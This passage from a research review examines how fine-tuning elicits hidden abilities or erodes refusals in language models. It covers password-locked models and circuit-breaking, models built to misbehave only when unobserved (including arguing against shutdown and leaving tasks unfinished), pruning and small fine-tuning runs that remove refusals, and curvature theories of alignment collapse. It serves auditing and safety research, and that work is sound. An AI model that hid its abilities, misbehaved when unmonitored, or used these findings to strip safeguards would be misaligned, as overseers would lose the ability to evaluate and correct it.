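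The "elicited" tasks might just have been easier. *Bits That Count* addresses this concern with controlled tests that change what a model knows before it meets the target task. Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training cut that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the trend in EDL per example from the pattern expected of teaching to the one expected of elicitation. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the EDL fell almost to zero, as it should if it measures learning that carries over to new examples.

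This is the best evidence for the view, because the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge directly instead of comparing tasks that might differ in other ways. It doesn't show what inside the model made the second task easier to learn. The lesson may well have given the model clearer directions for the relevant concepts, in which case the readability view would predict the same effect.

One result also suggests that something besides the number of bits matters. Small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the EDL passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. Tan and colleagues' adapters could store far more than 0.1 bits per parameter, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain the lower threshold in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause open.

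### Abilities hidden behind a password

Nobody knows for certain which abilities are latent in an ordinary model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They counted a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt could bring it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

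To lock a model, the researchers trained it to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answer to the same sort of question when it didn't. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to imitate the 1-billion-parameter Pythia unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning on good answers to prompts with no password.

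For programming, mathematics and explaining bugs in code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. For explaining bugs, however, no number of the standard demonstrations recovered all of it. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, recovery took a few hundred examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative and harder to memorize than a multiple-choice answer. Rough arithmetic supports them. If the model initially has no preference among four options, each correct letter supplies 2 bits, so 300 letters supply about 600. A single 300-token program supplies about 300 bits if each token supplies one. Example counts that differ by a factor of several hundred may therefore reflect similar amounts of information. This favors counting bits, but estimating the number of examples from a bit count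 requires knowing how many bits each example provides.

Fine-tuning probably did not teach these abilities afresh, because demonstrations in one subject restored others. Training on one category of mathematics problems unlocked the other categories. For a model locked on both programming and mathematics, examples of one generally restored the other, even when the two had different passwords. Although these tests used 512 demonstrations, programming solutions do not contain the mathematics that the model recovered. However, training on a new subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

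The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its hidden ability, however many answers it trained on. If the performance threshold is high enough, no number of these weaker answers is enough to reach it.

Reinforcement learning could sometimes replace demonstrations. Rewarding the model for correct programs brought back most of its programming ability. Reinforcement learning worked less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia, whose solutions were so poor that training had few correct answers to reinforce.

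The number of examples needed to recover a hidden ability also depended on how it was hidden. In a small test, Greenblatt and colleagues trained transformers with 18 million parameters to apply sequences drawn from 32 simple functions, with a lock that made the models treat half of the functions as doing nothing. Some models learned the task before the researchers added the lock, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to recover to the same level. In the first group, the ability was harder to recover when the researchers had used more data to add the lock. All of these models had the ability, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference.

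Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made a model's hidden abilities harder to bring out than ordinary password-locking does. They used circuit-breaking, a technique originally meant to stop harmful outputs by disrupting the representations that lead to them. On multiple-choice questions, clever prompting still revealed the abilities of both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the representations while the model runs, did not reveal them in either. When the hidden ability was writing code, only fine-tuning brought it out of the circuit-broken models.

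Steering is not probing, but its failure is a warning against assuming that someone who can edit the representations can recover whatever fine-tuning would.

Experiments on models trained to hide an ability may exaggerate how easy elicitation is. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained the strong behavior into the model just before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to bring out. An ability that a model picked up from scattered pretraining text, and has never shown under any prompt, could take many more examples to elicit.

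### Training only part of the adapter

Hidden behaviors raise a related problem. Most language models can write a rude answer when asked, but an auditor wants to know whether a model tends to write one unasked in some situation that nobody has thought to test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to detect such tendencies by measuring how readily the model learns to show them everywhere.

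Their method trains a randomly chosen fraction p of an adapter's parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behavior, usually for 100 steps. A language model then grades how strongly the trained model shows the behavior on new prompts. To compare behaviors that are not equally easy to learn, they divide by the score that full training of the adapter achieves:

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all the parameters)

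On this view, a model learns nothing if too few of its parameters are trainable and almost anything if all of them are. At some number in between, a model that already tends toward a behavior should learn it, while a model without that tendency should not.

The cleanest test used five pairs of models built from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Depending on the pair, it endorsed bad reasoning, left out an obvious danger, did only part of a task, argued against shutting down an AI system, or recommended a tempting short-term fix. Its partner saw the same instructions in training but always behaved well. Kane and colleagues first tried ten prompting attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer or casting it as a character other than an assistant. These drew the bad behavior from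 both models in each pair at indistinguishable rates.

They then trained both members of each pair on 450 examples of the behavior, without mentioning oversight. At 5% of parameters, the model with the hidden behavior scored higher than its partner in all five pairs. The gap was usually widest between 3% and 10%, but for the unfinished tasks it was widest between 10% and 50%.

The partners had learned to behave well in the situations where the other models misbehaved. This might have made them resistant to the new training, in which case the gap would reflect that resistance as much as the hidden behavior. A second test makes this less likely. Kane and colleagues trained each of the five misbehaving models on each of the five sets of examples, again changing 5% of parameters. Four of the models came close to the full behavior when trained on the set that matched their own hidden behavior,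 but not when trained on the others. None of the five learned to leave tasks unfinished, not even the one with that habit.

The examples don't have to match the hidden behavior exactly. AuditBench is a collection of models trained to have quirks and not to disclose them. Kane and colleagues compared seven of these models with Qwen3-14B, the model they came from, using 200 related examples for each. For a model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged the rapid release of powerful systems. The seven models learned such behaviors more readily than Qwen3-14B did, most clearly at 10% to 20% of parameters. However, the team had picked models that already showed their quirks clearly, so this was probably an easier test than an auditor would face.

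Two further tests used behavior that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it can start to sound distressed after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of an adapter's parameters made it express about as much distress as training all of them did, but two comparison models trained the same way fell well short of their own full-training scores. When the researchers compared behaviors within Gemma, training 5% of the parameters was enough for distress, while answering in Greek or filling answers with references to birds took at least 25%.

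Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of the adapter parameters were trained, R was 0.64 for the invented code execution and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. This difference necessarily disappears when all the parameters are trained, because R then equals 1 by definition. The raw scores of the paired models are better evidence that the difference is largest when training is restricted.

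One behavior may also have a high R and another a low R for reasons other than a hidden tendency. Developers train models hard not to abuse users or promote drugs, and may train them less against false claims about running code. The experiment could be detecting where safety training is strongest.

Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behavior or finds one that isn't there. The method works only for behaviors the auditor already suspects and can write examples of, and it doesn't reveal which situation triggers them. A more basic limit for predicting example counts is that the researchers varied the parameters and the training steps but kept the number of examples fixed. A behavior that is easy to learn with 5% of parameters might well need fewer examples too, but they did not test this.

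### Whether bits explain the example count

EDL is nearly an example count in different units. Donoway and colleagues describe it as an implicit measure of how many distinct examples a given performance requires. The slow model's 475 bits must have come from at least 475 labels if each contributed at most 1 bit. Computing EDL requires the loss on every training example and the finished model's test loss, so you can only compute it after fine-tuning, when you can already see how many examples it took.

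A company worried that ten examples will remove its model's refusals can train a copy on ten examples and check whether it still refuses. It doesn't need to convert the result into bits. The measurement becomes useful when a small training run can predict the result of a larger one, for instance if the first fifty examples show whether the next five thousand will matter. Donoway and colleagues list a similar open question, whether the early growth of EDL can predict the best performance a model will reach.

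The idea behind the measure does explain something, though it would be circular if "latent" meant only that few examples were enough. In the password experiments, the researchers knew from the password that the ability was there before they counted any demonstrations. The view predicted that few would be enough, and this was mostly right. The experiments that taught a skill beforehand also avoid the circularity.

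We rarely have such independent evidence for ordinary models. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it is not always clear whether it has revealed a hidden ability or taught it again. If we call the result elicitation because it took only ten examples, the label adds no information beyond the number of examples.

Even when the ability is certainly present, the view gives only a rough range for how much data fine-tuning needs. It doesn't explain why a lock learned from the start takes two to four times as much data to undo as one added later, or why circuit-breaking resists methods that defeat an ordinary lock. These differences must come from how the ability is stored or suppressed, and the number of bits measures only the effect of that.

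Averages can also hide the behaviors that matter most. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a rule that saves 1 bit per label but applies to only one request in a hundred. The average test loss falls by 0.01 bits. If the rule applies to requests for help with a weapon, the model's conduct changes a great deal, but the EDL measured over ordinary requests barely changes. A developer would have to measure EDL on the dangerous requests separately, which again requires knowing what to look for.

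These experiments provide less support than one might expect for the claim that training reveals latent behavior better than probing does. Kane and colleagues compared their method with prompting attacks, and Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering, but neither group compared a linear probe with fine-tuning on the same models. A probe that tracked the hidden behavior might have distinguished the paired models before any training.

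*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) suggests that the amount of information in a model's weights depends on the shape of the loss around them. It compares how far Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters can be compressed with each model's local learning coefficient, a measure of that shape that is lower when the trained weights can move in more ways without raising the loss much. Models with higher coefficients tended to be harder to compress, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training when compression stored each weight less precisely. This evidence concerns the bits that describe a whole model, not the bits that fine-tuning adds.

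## The view that the shape of the loss around the trained weights decides

A model may represent harmful requests clearly and still stop refusing them after a short fine-tuning run. On the third view, this happens because its refusals depend on a few directions in weight space along which the loss is sharply curved. The number of examples needed then depends on how quickly the chosen examples push the weights along those directions.

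### Deleting and freezing weights

The view grew partly out of experiments on individual weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama2-chat that its refusals need and its other abilities do not. They gave each weight W the score

|W · ∂L/∂W|

which estimates how much the loss L would change if they set that weight to zero. They computed the scores once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then picked the weights that scored high on the first list but not on the second. Removing less than 3% of the weights made the 7-billion-parameter model stop refusing almost all harmful test requests. Its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

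Wei and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each attention head to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. Over half the probes were more than 95% accurate. But at any given level of general accuracy, deleting the heads with the best probes removed fewer refusals than deleting the selected weights. A part of the network can therefore carry readable information about harm without being the part that refusals depend on.

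If refusals depended only on the selected weights, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should protect them. The researchers tried this while training on harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused:

| Weights frozen, most safety-critical first | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
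| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With the threshold at 50%, freezing a fifth of the weights raises the number of examples needed from at most ten to between 11 and 50, and freezing two-thirds does not raise it above 50. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights.

### Measuring sensitivity in every direction

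Fine-tuning moves billions of weights together, so a score for each weight separately misses a lot. The Fisher information matrix measures sensitivity to any joint movement. Suppose you nudge all the weights slightly in some direction and compare the model's answer probabilities before and after. In most directions they barely change, but in a few they change a great deal. The matrix is

F = the average of s·sᵀ, with s = ∇ log π(y | x)

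Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and s lists how fast the logarithm of that probability changes with each weight. The average is over prompts that test the behavior and the model's own answers to them. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the answers are to movement in that direction.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use F to estimate damage. They define alignment loss as the drop in the average log-probability of ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. For a small weight change Δθ,

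alignment loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The formula has no slope term because the model is assumed to start at the best possible point for the behavior, where the slope is zero. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another has 0.01, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.00005 in the second. An increase of 0.5 means that the probability of an ideal answer falls to about 61% of its former value, on a geometric average. The alignment-sensitive subspace consists of the few directions with the largest eigenvalues.

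With so few sensitive directions, training for an unrelated task should be safe. Springer and colleagues prove this for an update in a random direction. If the model has n weights and the step has length η, the expected alignment loss is about η²·Tr(F)/(2n), where Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues. For a model with a billion weights, 100 directions with an eigenvalue of 100, and no sensitivity elsewhere, a random step of length 0.1 causes an average alignment loss of 0.00000005, ten million times less than a step of the same length along one sensitive direction.

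Yet training on harmless data often weakens refusals, as it did for Wei and colleagues. The calculation leaves out that real updates follow the structure of the task instead of pointing in random directions, and that F changes as the weights move.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues argue that training can start safely and then curve into the sensitive directions. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three requirements. Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and P keeps only the part of a movement that lies in the alignment-sensitive subspace.

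1. A few directions hold nearly all the sensitivity. The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. Training starts in a safe direction. The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for a small ε.
3. The fine-tuning loss bends the path toward the sensitive subspace. The strength of this effect, ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖, is at least γ, where ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

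After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + ½t²·(∇g)g

The first term grows in proportion to t, like distance traveled at constant speed, and the second grows in proportion to t², like distance under constant acceleration. The second requirement nearly removes the first term inside the sensitive subspace, so drift into that subspace grows as t². Damage is proportional to the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴.

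An invented model with two weights shows the mechanism. Weight a has no effect on refusals, while weight b affects them strongly, with an eigenvalue of 100. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −a + ab. At first the loss slopes only along a, so training raises only a. Once a is above zero, the loss also slopes along b, and training starts to lower b. After time t, a is about t and b is about −½t², so the damage to refusals is about ½ × 100 × b² = 12.5t⁴.

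| Training time | Drift in the sensitive weight | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The general result is a lower bound on alignment loss early in training, proportional to γ²t⁴, so doubling the training time t multiplies the bound by 16. This smooth growth could look like a sudden collapse, because the damage stays tiny for a while and then climbs steeply.

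When examples directly oppose refusals, their gradient already has a component in the sensitive subspace, so drift grows with training time t and damage with t². Doubling the training time then only quadruples the damage. Qi and colleagues' ten examples of harmful compliance are presumably of this kind, so the quartic law would not cover the best-known case of a very small example count.

### What the law assumes

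The t in the law is training time, not the number of examples. Springer and colleagues analyze gradient flow, an idealized form of training that takes infinitely many tiny steps. In ordinary training, t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the examples affect the result through g and how it changes.

If the bound were exact, the time needed to do a given amount of damage would be proportional to 1/√γ. A task with four times the coupling would take half as long, and a hundredfold difference in training time would require a ten-thousandfold difference in coupling. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ in language models, and they say the curvature calculation it requires takes too much computation to be practical.

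They also assume that the starting model gives every answer exactly its ideal probability. A weaker version requires only that the alignment loss near the starting point is at least the value given by the quadratic formula, minus a cubic error. The loss must be smooth, and if the sensitive directions rotate during training, the coupling must be strong enough to outweigh the rotation. Even then, the result covers only an initial period of unspecified length.

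The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error of order t³ from a term of order t⁴, but for small t the error can be much larger than the term. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴. The two-weight example doesn't have this problem because its damage is exactly quadratic, but the general argument needs a tighter bound on the error.

### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler consequence of the theory, that fine-tuning does more damage when it moves the weights further along sensitive directions. They estimated F from gradients on 100 safe answers, using random projection to compress the gradient of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the first requirement demands. Part of this was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. They then defined

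Overlap Score = Δwᵀ F Δw

where Δw is the compressed difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. This is twice the estimated alignment loss.

They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, six of which had exactly 100 examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
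|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

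After full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was high for the last three datasets and much lower for the first three. The selected Alpaca instructions, which another team had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples, raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but the score did not clearly separate them from the benign data. Springer and colleagues suggest that random projection added noise, or that Alpaca is too varied for the score to work well. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. They think LoRA may introduce new dominant directions, which would make the original F a poor guide.

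Seven datasets can support only a weak claim. A random ranking would put the same three datasets on top about once in 35 tries, so luck is unlikely. But all three contain openly bad answers, so anyone who read them could have picked them out. The score failed on the selected Alpaca data, which were the useful test because they look harmless. The mathematics data are also a difficult case, since they made Qwen3 almost as harmful as bad medical advice did. The second model adds little independent evidence because it was trained on the same datasets.

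The score also can't forecast how many examples fine-tuning will need, because it is computed from the finished weights. Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk before deployment, but a developer has to fine-tune the model before using it. They didn't measure how damage grew during training, which a test of the quartic law would require. Their claim that degradation is inevitable under the condition doesn't extend to every run. For example, Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, almost the same as before training.

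### Whether safety has directions of its own

A developer who knew the sensitive directions might try to prevent fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. But this could hinder learning a harmless task that used the same directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility with five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the leading directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace.

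They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmful updates were no more concentrated there than mathematics updates, and neither kind was more concentrated there than in a random subspace of the same size. Changes inside the subspace affected behavior more than equally large changes elsewhere, but this was true of both kinds of training: mathematics updates raised mathematics scores, and harmful updates raised harmfulness.

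Next they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the resulting update that lay in the subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, while mathematics accuracy fell faster. They also compared the leading directions of different updates and found the largest overlap between harmful updates and mathematics updates. This counts against safety having its own directions, which safety training and harmful fine-tuning should share because they push refusals in opposite ways.

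The results for representations were similar. Representations of mathematics prompts sometimes overlapped more with those of harmful prompts than the representations of two sets of harmful prompts did with each other. A linear probe might still tell mathematics prompts from harmful ones, because two groups of texts can vary along the same main directions and have different averages, as in the earlier worked example.

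The weight experiments do not directly contradict Springer and colleagues either. Ponkshe and colleagues used the directions in which safety training had moved the weights furthest, while the Fisher matrix identifies the directions in which a small movement would change the answers most. Training can move the weights far in a flat direction, so the two sets may differ. The theory also doesn't require the sensitive directions to matter only for safety. But the overlaps cast doubt on its second requirement. If harmless training shares directions with safety training from the start, damage would grow with t² instead of t⁴.

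A related difficulty is that the weights identified as safety-critical depend partly on the requests used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, applied four published methods to ten sets of harmful requests. With the score that Wei and colleagues used, the weights selected for all ten sets made up 28% to 46% of those selected for at least one. Excluding weights that also mattered for ordinary requests lowered this to between 15% and 26%. Ten small selections would share almost no weights by chance, so some weights do seem to matter across sets. Still, using one set of requests misses many of the weights that another set would identify. Springer and colleagues' theory allows for this by giving each alignment skill its own Fisher matrix, but a developer would then need many measurements instead of one.

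Both teams are pessimistic about defenses that block certain directions. Ponkshe and colleagues expect them to block useful learning too, while Springer and colleagues expect the sensitive directions to shift away from the blocked ones. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) is more encouraging. Its defense restricts weight updates so that they do not shift the model's activations on harmful prompts, and it needs only 200 to 300 prompts to set up. The harmfulness score was 3.6% with this restriction and 52.0% without it, while accuracy on the new task hardly differed (28.0% and 28.6%). So shared directions do not rule out protection in practice, at least for the training run it tested. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety overlaps heavily with general learning, and proposes separating the two by describing the weights in different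 coordinates.

### Safety routing

Another possibility is that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of harm intact and breaks its connection to the output. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, call this connection safety routing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless Alpaca instructions, starting either from the released model or from versions with additional safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests:

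| Starting model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| With 256 added safety examples, full fine-tuning | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| With 10,000 added safety examples, full fine-tuning | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Released model, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |

Under full fine-tuning, fifty times as many examples made little difference, so any steep early growth was over by 100 examples. With a threshold of 40%, 100 examples are enough for full fine-tuning but not for LoRA. Both runs start from the same model, so no measurement of that model alone, whether of its representations or its curvature, could give the right example count for both.

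The curvature measurements support part of Springer and colleagues' account. The largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. But training on 10,000 added safety examples lowered the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Under the quadratic formula, this should have made refusals far harder to disturb, but 100 harmless examples raised compliance from zero to 59.6%.

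The way Guo and colleagues estimated curvature may explain this. They used the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse. They also took their 100 test inputs from the added safety data, so low curvature may show only that the model had learned those refusals well. The same problem affects their main finding, that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's MLP matrices rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. A model that has stopped refusing gives refusals a low probability, which by itself tends to enlarge the gradient. That effect would not explain why curvature kept falling in the middle layers, so the location of the change may still be informative.

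To test the routing idea, the researchers copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying at the first word. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model computes its first word directly from that output, so the replacement would restore most of the preference wherever in the model the change arose.

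The ease of restoring the safety behavior is better evidence that the underlying representations survived. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. Without retraining, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 added safety examples.

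### Where the predictions differ

The curvature view and the representation view partly overlap. Springer and colleagues prove that if the error signals at a layer span only r dimensions, the Fisher matrix for a d-by-d weight matrix has at most r·d nonzero eigenvalues out of d². With r = 10 and d = 4,096, that is 0.24% of them. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies models that classify text as harmful or safe, combines the two views by finding the directions that best separate harmful from harmless representations and weighting them by an estimate of curvature.

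After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama's harmfulness ranged from 1.38 to 4.51 depending on the dataset. This result favors the curvature view, which predicts that the number of examples needed to remove refusals varies between datasets because each has its own gradient and its own coupling. If readability alone determined that number, it would be the same for every dataset, because a probe's accuracy on harmful requests is a single value for the starting model.

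The two views also make different predictions about two models whose probes are equally accurate but whose loss on refusals differs in curvature. The readability view predicts that both models will lose their refusals after a similar number of examples, while the curvature view predicts that the model with sharper curvature will need fewer. Guo and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this, and in it a hundredfold drop in measured curvature gave only modest protection. A fair test would need a measure of curvature that doesn't fall simply because the model has become more confident.

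Both views can explain quick recovery. The concept of harm may still have been readable, or a steep loss may have given the safety examples a strong gradient. But only the representation view makes a prediction about latent abilities. The curvature theory describes how a model loses behavior it already performs almost perfectly, so it gives no estimate of how many examples would bring out an ability the model has never shown.

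## What direct tests of probes against fine-tuning found

A direct test of the readability view would measure how readable many concepts are in a model, fine-tune the model on a behavior that depends on each concept in turn, and check whether the more readable concepts needed fewer examples. Two studies come close to this. Lovering and colleagues measured how much evidence fine-tuning needed, but they did not use a probe on a frozen model to predict it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used such a probe, but they measured the model's accuracy after a fixed amount of training rather than how many examples it needed.

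### Two rules that fit the same examples

When researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. For example, it accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". Yes was the right answer for 90% of the training pairs with reused words. Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. Lovering and colleagues wanted to know why a model would rely on word overlap when a better feature was available.

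In their experiments, a target feature always determines the correct label, and a competing feature usually appears alongside it. Each training set starts with equal numbers of examples that have both features and examples that have neither, so a rule based on either feature fits perfectly. The researchers then include some counterexamples, which have the competing feature without the target. A model that relies on the competing feature gets these wrong. Lovering and colleagues expected the number of counterexamples needed to depend on

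relative extractability = codelength of the competing feature / codelength of the target feature

A value above 1 means that the target is the easier of the two to learn.

The first test used a small network that read strings of ten numbers, where the competing feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the target's codelength was over a thousand times that of the competing feature, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large part of the data.

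In the main experiment, models classified English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, using 20 pairs of features. One target was agreement between subject and verb, and one of its competitors was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" produces a counterexample, because the sentence becomes ungrammatical while "lawyer" stays singular. Other competitors included sentence length, tense and particular words.

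Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned each model on sets of about 2,000 sentences in which counterexamples made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. They recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, passed 0.99. In a set of 2,000, 0.1% is about two counterexamples and 5% is about 100. The recorded rate therefore comes close to a count of the examples needed, but it covers only those that separate the two rules, and the model also trained on many others.

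The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the rate of counterexamples needed. GloVe is an older set of word vectors, and the researchers used it with a small network.

| Model | Relative extractability | Codelength of the target alone | Codelength of the competitor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
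| GloVe | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

The first column is negative because models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the competitor. The target's codelength alone predicted the number of counterexamples poorly, with a correlation of 0.48 at best and almost none for RoBERTa and GPT-2. In every model except T5, the competitor's difficulty was a better predictor than the target's.

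Inability to learn some targets does not explain this result, because BERT and T5 both scored above 99% on every target feature when the researchers tested it by itself. When the target was easier to extract than its competitor, models often learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

### Why the competing rule matters

A competing rule can change the number of examples needed. In a hypothetical example, an ideal learner chooses whichever rule takes fewer bits in total, including the bits needed to list its exceptions. The target rule takes 200 bits to learn and has no exceptions. The competing rule takes 20 bits, but every counterexample is an exception to it. Listing k exceptions among 1,000 sentences takes log₂ C(1000, k) bits, where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose them.

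The competing rule starts with a 180-bit advantage, which takes 28 counterexamples to eliminate. If the competing rule took 150 bits to learn, six counterexamples would be enough. If it took more than 200 bits, the learner would choose the target rule without seeing any counterexamples. The target rule is equally hard to learn in all three cases.

Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but it suggests that the difference between the two codelengths should matter. In the experiment, the difference predicted the rate about as well as the ratio did, with correlations of −0.84 for BERT and −0.74 for T5.

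This is a problem for the simplest form of the readability view. If the demonstrations fit two rules, the readability of the competing concept matters too, not just that of the intended one.

### How far the result goes

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only twenty feature pairs. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.59 to −0.93 for BERT and −0.07 to −0.77 for GPT-2. The true intervals are probably wider, because the pairs share three grammatical phenomena and the researchers tried only seven rates, so many pairs must tie.

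A more basic limit is that these codelengths come from training all the model's parameters, so each one is itself a result of fine-tuning. The target feature's codelength is especially close to the outcome it is used to predict. Sentences with only the target feature were hard to generate, so the researchers trained the model to tell counterexamples from sentences with both features, which is the same distinction it later has to learn from a small number of counterexamples.

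The experiment shows that the speed of one fine-tuning run predicts how much evidence another will need. This supports the view that training brings out what is already latent in the model, but it does not show what role linear geometry plays.

Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

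### Features that models know but do not prefer

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the same kind of competition in *Learning Which Features Matter* while varying the amount of pretraining. They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion.

They first fine-tuned each model on tasks that depended on a single feature. Most models scored close to perfectly, even on kinds of sentences left out of the training data, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly on two of the four grammatical features. The researchers excluded failed cases from the main comparison, so it covers only features that a model could learn.

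Next they trained the models on 20 ambiguous tasks, in which the labels fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 contained an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept", and was in title case. Some training sets included a few examples that contradicted the surface rule.

| Words of pretraining | Contradicting examples, out of 10,000, at which the grammatical rule began to win |
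|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully even at 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Sometimes none |

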